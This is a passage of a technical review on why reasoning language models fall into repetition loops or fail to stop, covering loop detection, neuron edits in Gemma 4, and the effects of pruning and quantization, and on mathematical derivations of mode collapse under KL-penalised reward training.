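Measurements from before the verbatim loop are more informative. Duan and colleagues averaged the hidden states within each sentence and sorted them into 200 clusters. The sentences began to cycle through the same clusters while their wording still varied, which showed that meaning repeated before wording did. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent and received more attention just before a loop. This fits the idea that loops begin when a model can't make progress, but the words may be a symptom of that difficulty rather than a trigger for the loop.

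The researchers used these signs to predict verbatim loops. They accumulated a classifier's score from sentence to sentence and raised an alarm if the total stayed high. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the alarm came before the loop in 74% of looping responses, by almost 1,700 tokens on average, but it also went off in 24% of normal responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses looped, there would be 37 useful alarms and 228 false ones.

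Duan and colleagues found that once a loop had started, attention concentrated on the beginning of the text and the latest tokens. Models often show this pattern in normal text too, but in a loop the latest tokens are all copies. The researchers argue that this attention pattern keeps the loop going. Their measurements show only a correlation, since the copies could attract attention without being needed for the loop.

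*LoopGuard* tested this by editing the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens that a language model's attention heads draw on. When the method detects a loop, it deletes the repeated ending from the cache and keeps the opening and a thin sample of the rest. This reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops. Continuing a loop therefore depends on access to the recent copies. The experiment doesn't show which components use them, because the deletion hides the text from every head at once.

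### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models to stop loops in factual lists. In eight prompts, they asked for the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, Marvel films, US presidents, EU member states and noble gases. They ran each prompt eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, with up to 1,536 tokens per run. The smallest model, E2B, produced only soft loops, nearly all of them on constellations. All loops in the 26-billion-parameter model were tight. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, produced both kinds and looped mostly with reasoning on.

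To find candidates for editing, the researchers recorded a loop, zeroed the output of one layer at a time, and measured how the probability of the repeating token changed. They then estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the token's log-probability to that activation.

In E2B, the test misidentified where to edit the network to stop loops. At one step in a constellation loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing one component in layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and components in layers 14 and 15 had even larger effects. But editing neurons in these later layers didn't reliably stop loops, and in one case the model settled on a different constellation.

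The best edit was to a layer-10 neuron whose removal changed the probability at that point by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens. Zeroing the three layer-10 neurons that most promoted the loop reduced the number of loops in 128 outputs from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated them. The researchers chose a milder reversal and amplified a neuron in layer 12, because this did less harm to performance on other benchmarks.

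The other models needed different edits. Zeroing three neurons was enough in E4B, the second-smallest model, but the 31-billion-parameter model required zeroing 1,062. The 26-billion-parameter model has 128 alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. The researchers switched off three of its 3,840 experts.

They had chosen all these edits using the original prompts, so they then tested them on six other prompts with new random seeds. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, with the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers:

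| Model | Chosen edit | Loops before, of 96 outputs | Loops after chosen edit | Average after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26 billion | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31 billion | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |

Overall, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. The chosen edits clearly worked better than random ones in E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model, but random edits worked just as well in the 26-billion-parameter model. The one-neuron edit to E2B did much worse here than on the original prompts. It stopped five loops but caused three new ones, so the total fell only from 6 to 4.

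Four of the six prompts were rewordings of the originals, and all the loops occurred on those four. The edits therefore carried over to new wordings and seeds, but the test can't show that they prevent loops on new tasks. With reasoning on, the two-neuron version of E2B finished only 33 of 48 responses, compared with 44 for the original, and listed fewer distinct items.

### Is there a single loop circuit?

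The Gemma results make it unlikely that a single circuit sustains loops whatever the prompt. Such a circuit would be one set of components, perhaps with close counterparts in other models. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their analysis on six loops each from E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had edited. Even for two loops on the same prompt, the rankings of neurons were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.06 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

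The best neurons to edit also depended on the prompt. The 31-billion-parameter model often got stuck repeating "The Message" for *Firefly* and "The Detail" for *The Wire*. Zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts reduced the number of loops in 64 outputs from 13 to 9 at best. Zeroing the top neurons from each prompt's own list eliminated the loops.

Unstable neuron rankings are limited evidence that loops have several mechanisms, because the method only approximates each neuron's effect and could give noisy results even if a stable circuit existed. But the differences between natural and copied loops in Pythia also suggest several mechanisms, as does the limited effect of ablating repetition neurons. Transformers probably share a general ability to copy, which induction heads help to provide, while the other components that sustain a loop vary with the model and the prompt.

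Similar edits can work in different model families. On 400 prompts selected to make Qwen3.5-4B loop, reversing 100 neurons reduced looping outputs from 181 to 104, stopping 111 loops but introducing 34. This result doesn't show that the models share a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that finding one causal pathway doesn't rule out others.

### Stopping a loop without removing its cause

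Researchers can see that a neuron is active during loops by observing it, but they have to change it to find out whether it affects the output. The result also depends on how they change it, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, used six kinds of intervention. In E2B, zeroing three neurons left some loops, while reversing one left none on the same prompts. A researcher who had tried only zeroing would have underestimated that neuron's influence.

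An intervention can stop a loop without changing its cause. Suppose a repeating token leads the next most likely token by 2 logits, because copying heads contribute 5 in its favour and all other components together contribute 3 against it. Editing an unrelated neuron could shift the difference by 3 logits toward the other token, which would end the loop under greedy decoding even though the copying heads are unchanged. This may be why random edits also stopped some loops in Gemma.

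The cause may also be a missing fact, which breaking the loop won't supply. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two larger Gemma models up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with reasoning on, for the prompts about *Firefly*, *The Wire* and constellations. The table shows how the 48 outputs from each version ended:

| Model | Version | Loop | Unresolved self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | Original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
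| 26 billion | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31 billion | Original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31 billion | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both edited models looped less but also finished less often. In most cases where an edit prevented a loop, the model seems to have kept correcting itself without reaching a resolution. The researchers consider missing knowledge a plausible explanation but did not test it directly.

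Missing knowledge can't explain every failure, because the edit also disrupted lists that the original model could complete. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original 31-billion-parameter model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight attempts. Before answering, it checked the last letters of the alphabet, noting "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. The edited model completed the list only once. In the other attempts, it skipped this check and kept correcting itself.

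In the 26-billion-parameter model, the researchers also switched off experts that were active during long self-correction. This removed late tight loops but caused new ones in five of eight attempts at the Pokémon list. The researchers suspect the model also uses these experts to check its work on ordinary tasks.

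## Pruned and quantized models: failing to stop or failing to reason

Developers often compress language models to fit them into less memory. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as individual weights, whole layers or, in mixture-of-experts models, whole experts. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, such as 2 or 4 instead of the usual 16. Two bits can represent only four values, so the rounding is coarse.

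Pruning and quantization can both make a model loop. They are also useful for experiments because researchers can damage the same model by a known amount. A pruned model differs from the original only in its missing parts, while a small model differs from a large one in many ways. Researchers can also run the original to see which problems it solves and where it stops. When the compressed version fails on one of these problems, it may no longer be able to find the answer, or it may find the answer and keep generating text.

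### Wrong answers and missing answers

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, tried to separate these two failures. They set between 10% and 70% of the weights in six reasoning models to zero, a share known as the sparsity, and gave each model up to 16,384 tokens per response. They then checked how the pruned models did on problems that the intact model had solved. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the harder MATH-500 problems, on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems:

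| Problems | Sparsity | Correct | No final answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50% | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| MATH-500 | 70% | 26% | 67% | 7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 60% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 70% | 13% | 73% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60% | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| LiveCodeBench | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

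On MATH-500, non-termination rose from 3.8% at 50% sparsity to 16.8% at 60%, while wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The rate of wrong answers was already about 5% at 10% sparsity, so many of these errors probably reflect ordinary variation between random samples. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with non-termination rising from 2.4% to 16.4%.

The other two benchmarks, AIME and LiveCodeBench, don't fit this pattern as well. At 60% sparsity, more than a quarter of the responses to their contest and programming problems ended in a wrong answer. Of the responses that finished, 94% were correct on MATH-500, but only 62% on AIME and 48% on LiveCodeBench. Even the 94% may overstate what the model can still do, because the model probably finishes easier problems more often.

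### What the unfinished traces contain

At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 traces already contained the right answer. It typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens, or 13% of the way through. To find these answers, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the correct value after phrases such as "thus the answer". Gemini 2.5 Flash's results matched the search results in 96% of 250 sampled traces.

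The other 59% of the traces never stated the right answer, perhaps because the model needed more tokens. To test this, the researchers let unfinished AIME responses continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit. At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter model finished only 10 of its 68 unfinished responses, and none was correct. The larger model finished 4 of 73, and one was correct.

The researchers conclude that the token limit was not the main problem. But their results at 50% sparsity suggest that many of these failures were not purely failures to stop. With the longer limit, the pruned model finished 36 of its 51 unfinished responses but got only two right. The intact model finished 20 of 24 and got none right. The test included AIME problems that the intact model couldn't solve, so many of the unfinished responses would probably never have reached a correct answer.

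### Recognising the end without reaching it

A pruned model might fail to stop because it no longer detects the end of a solution. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by feeding the pruned models correct traces from the intact model (teacher forcing) and measuring the probability of the marker at the point where the intact model had stopped.

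For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the average probability of the stopping marker at the right point was 99.6% at 50% sparsity, 92.4% at 60% and 4.0% at 70%. Heavier pruning therefore damages a stopping signal that moderate pruning leaves largely intact. Even at 70%, the marker was far more likely at the right point than elsewhere in the trace.

This test gives the pruned model a finished solution written by a better model. Recognising where that solution ends is easier than writing a solution. At 70% sparsity, OpenThinker3-7B still gave the end marker an average probability of 58% at the right point on MATH-500, but it failed to finish 99% of the problems its unpruned version had solved.

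The researchers also compared the probability of repeating the previous paragraph with that of continuing to the next new one, using the first 32 tokens of each. On AIME traces, the log-probability of repeating was 15.3 lower than that of continuing in the intact 7-billion-parameter model. The gap shrank to 9.6 at 60% sparsity and 5.0 at 70%.

The models also continued from points where the text already determined the answer. A new paragraph was followed by one that largely repeated earlier text 2.6% of the time in the intact model and 6.4% of the time in the model pruned to 60% sparsity. After a repeated paragraph, the chance of another was 3% in the intact model and 33% in the pruned one. Two thirds of the pruned model's repeated paragraphs were therefore followed by new text, so many of these traces were not stuck in a verbatim loop.

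### Fewer ways out of a loop

Pruning also makes loops more common in ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues removed either whole layers or parts of layers from Llama models, fine-tuned them on instruction data, and had them continue Wikipedia passages. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the share of repetitive texts rose from 5.9% in the intact model to between 12% and 15%. Under greedy decoding, it rose from 26.6% to about 63%.

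One explanation of why a pruned model stays in a loop is based only on the tokens that top-p sampling keeps. If a is the total probability of the tokens that continue the loop and e that of the tokens that leave it, the probability of staying is a/(a + e). For example, if the sampler keeps one token that continues the loop, with probability 0.80, and one that leaves it, with probability 0.12, the model has an 87% chance of staying in the loop at each step. If pruning changes these probabilities to 0.89 and 0.03, that chance rises to 97%. Over 20 such steps, the chance of still being in the loop rises from 6% to 52%.

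Pruned models usually undergo some retraining to match the intact model's probabilities, but the standard method may not fix the looping. It weights errors by the intact model's probabilities, so it does little to correct a pruned model that favours tokens to which the intact model gave almost no probability, and these tokens can lead to loops. Lee and colleagues therefore propose FOCUS, which gives more weight to tokens about which the intact model is confident. A second method, RePAIR, regenerates a looping text from the point where the loop began and trains the model to prefer the version without the loop. Both methods reduced repetition and raised perplexity only slightly.

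### Steering a model towards an ending

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make pruned models stop without retraining them. From the same starting points, they collected continuations that finished and others that ran to the length limit. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted the unfinished average from the finished one. They could then add the resulting direction to the model's hidden state in one layer, at every token, to push the model towards finishing.

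With this steering, the 7-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity finished 88.5% of its MATH-500 responses, up from 78.2%, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.7%. Steering in the opposite direction cut the share of finished LiveCodeBench responses from 34.2% to 1.8%, which is good evidence that the steering direction affects stopping.

Accuracy gains were modest, averaging 3.7 percentage points at 60% sparsity across all six models and three benchmarks. In a more careful test with 16 responses per problem, three of four combinations of model and benchmark showed statistically significant gains of between 1 and 2 points.

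Steering mainly helped where the model had not finished. On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, it turned between 26% and 44% of unfinished responses into correct ones, depending on the model, while rerunning the model did so for 17%. Among responses that had finished with a wrong answer, steering corrected 31% and rerunning corrected 32%. The method therefore restores the model's ability to stop but doesn't improve its reasoning. All six models had at most 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason from example traces, so the results may not apply to larger models or to those trained with rewards.

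### A model with a quarter of its experts

A much larger model also loops after pruning. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, studied Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model with 122 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. The pruned version keeps 64 of them. To separate the effect of pruning from that of quantization, Jha copied the remaining experts unchanged from a 2-bit version of the full model. The table shows the results on 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

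| Version | Solved | Reached the limit | Looping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, 2-bit | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Full, 2-bit | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| Full, 4-bit | 110 | 8 | 0 |

The full model never looped at 2 bits, so quantization alone did not cause the loops. Jha did not test a pruned model at 4 bits, so quantization may still have contributed. The loops could account for most of the drop in score, since only about 5 of the pruned model's responses finished with a wrong answer.

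Changing the sampler recovered some of the loss. A presence penalty of 1.5 over the last 20,480 tokens raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86 and reduced loops from 44 to 25. On 124 other problems, the increase from 74 to 80 solved was too small to rule out chance.

Jha then added a rule called stop-and-redraw, which stops the output once the same block of text, up to 6,000 characters long, has occurred about six times in a row. The model then starts again with a new random seed, for at most three attempts in total. On saved responses, the rule caught 72 of 74 that had run to the limit, typically after about 6,000 tokens. It would have wrongly stopped 2 of 360 that went on to pass.

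With the penalty on, the model solved 89 of 130 new problems at the first attempt and 104 after redrawing. The redrawing rule doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the gain can't come from picking the best of several finished answers. For at least 15 problems, the pruned model could still find a solution but had got stuck before reaching it.

An attempt to edit the loops out of the network failed. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an edit to four attention heads that removed the directions those heads wrote most strongly on looping tokens. The edit raised the score from 71 to 81 on the problems used to design it. On 124 other problems, the edited model solved 68, down from 74, and reached the limit slightly more often. The edits to Gemma 4 also depended heavily on the prompts used to choose them.

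Jha's last repair added small trained corrections to the remaining experts and restored two experts per layer. Jha trained the corrections to match the full model's expert outputs on text that included the pruned model's own long responses, and chose the settings and the rule for judging success before running the 130 new problems. With the penalty and redrawing applied to both versions, the repaired model solved 116 problems and the unrepaired one solved 104, a gain of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 15.4).

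The repair reduced finished wrong answers from 16 to 8 and problems that still ended in a loop from 9 to 4. More of the gain therefore came from better answers than from fewer loops, although Jha had set out to repair the loops. The pruned model had evidently lost some of its ability as well. The study covers one model and one family of programming problems, and it can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the restored experts.

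### Loops from quantization

Other studies do find loops when they compress models to about 2 bits without pruning. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. At 2 bits, the smaller model looped on almost every benchmark, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 17.2%. The larger one looped mainly on hard mathematics and science questions.

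The researchers distinguish loops that begin before the model has given any answer from those that begin after one. Both became more common with 2-bit quantization. On GPQA Diamond, raising the token limit from about 4,000 to 32,000 improved the accuracy of the intact 32-billion-parameter model but only lengthened the 2-bit version's traces. Low accuracy didn't always come with loops. On three commonsense benchmarks, the 2-bit version of the larger model usually finished its reasoning but gave more wrong answers.

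A method called loop rescue raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%. When it detects a loop, it either accepts an answer given earlier in the trace or passes the problem to the uncompressed model. Some of the recovered answers therefore came from the uncompressed model, so the 57-point gain doesn't measure how much the 2-bit model could still solve.

Loops can also appear in models quantized to 3 bits. In one example from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 3-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the correct intermediate result on a MATH-500 problem, then kept writing "wait" and "but", tried other approaches, and never finished.

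*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why long answers suffer most. The researchers rounded Qwen3 models to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight, after which the models could not solve any mathematics or programming problems. They then trained the rounded models to match the originals on fixed texts. This restored an average of 86% of the original score on short questions that required no written answer, but only 27% on MATH-500.

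Training on fixed texts, like ordinary training, doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities at each step. Once it changes a token, the model continues from text that its training may not have covered, and further deviations can build up. After this training, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached the token limit on 95% of MATH-500 problems, and 70% of its outputs ended in repetition. The figures for the original model were 27% and 12%.

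Chen and colleagues therefore trained the rounded model on its own outputs, using a larger intact model's rating of each token and a reward for correct answers. Repetition fell from 70% to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original model's 27.2%. On easier school problems, the retrained model scored slightly above the original, so the training probably taught it some mathematics as well as how to finish. *Right On Q* (2026) also trained 2-bit and 3-bit Qwen3 models on their own outputs, which made responses shorter and less repetitive.

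These results don't contradict Jha's, because the models were much smaller and the researchers used other rounding methods. The rounding method strongly affects how much damage compression does, so two models stored at about 2 bits can be damaged to very different degrees.

### When loops give way to incoherent text

A low loop rate can mean that a model is too badly damaged to repeat itself. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed increasing numbers of layers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers without a long reasoning trace. With nine of its 36 layers gone, about a quarter of the parameters, 84% of its outputs on 192 prompts ended in repetition. When they removed more layers, the text became incoherent instead.

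The researchers also fed the looping outputs to the intact model. It gave the repeated tokens an average log-probability equivalent to a probability of about 99.997%, so once deep in a loop, it would almost certainly have continued it too. In such cases, pruning matters mainly because it makes the model more likely to enter the loop and get through its early stages.

### How much of the loss was ability?

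On the harder MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 85.1% before pruning and 70.2% at 60% sparsity, a loss of 14.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the pruned model would have scored 75.2% if every unfinished trace that had stated the right answer counted as correct. When they cut the reasoning off after 8,192 tokens and asked for an answer, the pruned model scored 75.0%. By both of these rough measures, about a third of the loss came solely from failing to stop.

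That share is uncertain. If 41% of the unfinished traces contained the right answer, counting them all would add about 9 points rather than 5. The lower estimate may rely on a stricter rule for what counts as stating an answer. But a trace can state several answers, and the model might not have chosen the right one.

Lost ability explained more of the drop in programming scores. The 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 73.2% to 37.6% at 60% sparsity. Steering raised it to 42.9%, while retraining the remaining weights on correct traces from the intact model raised it to 51.8%. On the original 120 problems, the penalty and redrawing recovered 17 of the 36 that Jha's model lost to pruning, although with twice the token limit.

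Heavier pruning increases the loss in accuracy that a failure to stop can't explain. At 70% sparsity, asking the 7-billion-parameter model for an answer raised its MATH-500 score from 21.9% to 43.3%. This again recovered about a third of the loss, but the model still scored 42 points below the unpruned version, compared with 10 points below at 60% sparsity.

The distinction between failing to stop and failing to reason also doesn't hold when a model loops because it can't find the next step. The training experiments showed that a model can repeat an easy step instead of taking a hard one that it hasn't learned well. A pruned model may loop for the same reason. In that case, it fails to stop because it has lost some of its reasoning ability, and ending the loop only produces a wrong answer.

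Pruning can also remove some of a model's underlying ability. Zhang and colleagues removed four layers from their Qwen3 model and sampled up to 64 answers per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pruned model was correct on 49% of single attempts but solved 91% of the problems at least once, compared with 88% for a single greedy attempt by the intact model. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it solved 3% with one attempt and 20% with 64, compared with 75% for the intact model. The pruned model could therefore still solve most of the mathematics problems if someone could identify the correct attempt, but much of its programming ability was missing even with 64 attempts.

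## Derivations of why reward training narrows a language model's output

Sampling a model 64 times helps only if the attempts differ. Reward training, which developers use to make models more helpful or accurate, often makes the attempts more alike. This is a form of mode collapse, and several researchers have tried to derive it mathematically from the training objective.

In reward training, a model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human ratings, or from an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model that training started from.

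### The best possible model under a KL penalty

The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities π lie from the reference model's probabilities π_ref:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. With R(y) as the reward for answer y and β as the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

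The solution is well known, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target, the reference model reweighted by exp(R/β).

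Z cancels when comparing two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.02, the better answer ends up exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. The table shows how strongly this depends on β:

| β | Ratio of the two answers | Share of the better answer, if there are only two |
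|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | Almost 100% |

### Why usual settings aim at a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the objective causes the loss of variety. A model would lose variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation, because the objective's target is narrow.

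Reward training can narrow a model's output when the penalty is weak, because small differences in reward then become enormous differences in probability. A penalty weight of β = 0.001 is reportedly common. A reward model rarely gives two good stories exactly the same score, so a trivial preference can make the trained model write one of them almost every time.

An automatic check gives correct answers equal rewards, so the exponential term is 1 and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 30% and another 2%. Training can remove the wrong answers, which raises the two to about 94% and 6%, but the ratio remains 15 to 1 whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty doesn't help the rarer answer. This explains why an existing imbalance persists, but not why it would get worse.

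If a rarer answer also has a higher reward, β determines which of the two is more likely after training. In one simulation, the more common of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had 1.0. Their log-probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, the two answers are equally likely after training when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

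The researchers' correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target gives all good answers the same probability. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + β(ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. With β = 0.02, the rarer answer in the example with 30% and 2% would receive a reward of 1.054 instead of 1. In practice, MARA picks the anchor from each batch of sampled answers, so it can't promote a good answer that the model never produces.

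GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, across a range of β values. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The theory doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs. Most collapsed to 1, which the original model preferred, but the rest settled on 2. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, which keeps the original model's preference when rewards are equal. Something in the training process must also have narrowed the output.

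MARA's benefit was smaller on open-ended chat prompts. The average number of distinct answers in ten attempts was 3.9 under a comparable method and 4.1 to 4.6 with MARA, but a measure of similarity in meaning barely changed. One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts. If one joke has fifty acceptable wordings and another has two, the first still gets 25 times as much probability in total.

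### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

A more common explanation is the type of KL divergence used. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it has two versions. For a fixed target p, the reverse version, KL(π‖p), heavily penalises a model π for producing answers that are unlikely under p, so researchers call it mode-seeking. The forward version, KL(p‖π), heavily penalises the model for leaving out answers that are likely under p, so they call it mode-covering.

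The equation for J shows that ordinary reward training minimises a reverse KL divergence to its target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this is why models concentrate on some likely answers and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and calls forward KL the ideal solution. Computing forward KL exactly is impractical, so the paper's method approximates it within groups of sampled answers.

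GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model flexible enough to represent both peaks of a two-peaked target can match them under either reverse or forward KL. The usual intuition, that reverse KL covers one peak and forward KL stretches across both, comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve. On this view, switching from reverse to forward KL won't make the output more varied if the target has only one peak.

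They also point out that replacing the penalty with its forward version, KL(π_ref‖π), doesn't turn reward training into forward-KL matching. It produces a different target:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratios unchanged. For the two equally likely answers with rewards 0.1 apart, the better one ends up about 10 times as likely at β = 0.02 and 200 times as likely at β = 0.001. That is far gentler than the reverse version, but one answer still dominates.

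*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for competing solution strategies. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β(1 − s)/Δ of the probability, where s is the best strategy's share in the reference model. In the example with β = 0.02, the limit is 10%, and the other strategies' exact share is 9%.

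### Possible answers with negligible probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof starts from the same optimum. An exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse to a single answer or to a distribution with "low support" (one that covers few answers).

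Both results are mathematically correct, because a positive probability can be very small. At β = 0.02, the weaker of the two answers has a probability of 0.7%, so a user who asked 100 times would have about an even chance of ever seeing it. At β = 0.001, nobody would see it. The proof rules out an answer becoming impossible, but not mode collapse in the ordinary sense.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

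Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance, so they can't explain why a trained model would be narrower than its reference. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the people who rate answers make the rewards unequal. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters score answers this way, a reward model trained on their scores will learn the same preference.

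The researchers use the reference model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus random noise, where R_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. Among answers of equal quality, raising the reference probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ, which makes the most probable answer even more probable.

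To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

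Suppose two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60% and 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the probabilities become 94% and 6%. With β = 1, they would be only 65% and 35%.

This example probably overstates the effect for long answers. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the same only for a one-token answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of L tokens is 1 + α/(Lβ). For two answers of 100 tokens each and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.057, and the split moves only from 60/40 to 60.6/39.4. The test is therefore good evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but weaker evidence that the bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse in stories or essays.

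Some of the measured bias in the ratings could be a reasonable preference for better writing. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may also be more predictable to a language model.

If raters are biased toward conventional answers, better reward models won't remove that bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include it, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change that. Zhang and colleagues instead try to recover variety with a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities.

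### Answers that grow because they are already common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training rather than its end point. Their main theorem leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that training adjusts one logit per answer by small steps in the direction that most increases the average reward. The logit of answer i then grows at the rate

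pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the answer's current probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Because the rate includes pᵢ, an answer that is already common grows faster than an equally good rare one.

For example, suppose one correct answer starts at 30%, another at 20%, and a wrong answer at 50%, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the two correct answers' logits initially grow at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. Solving the equations for this case gives the first correct answer 82% and the second 17% when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. Their ratio has risen from 1.5 to almost 5, whereas the optimum under a KL penalty keeps it at 1.5. This mechanism could explain why the models in the 1-or-2 task collapsed so completely, and why a few collapsed to 2, if chance put that answer ahead early in training.

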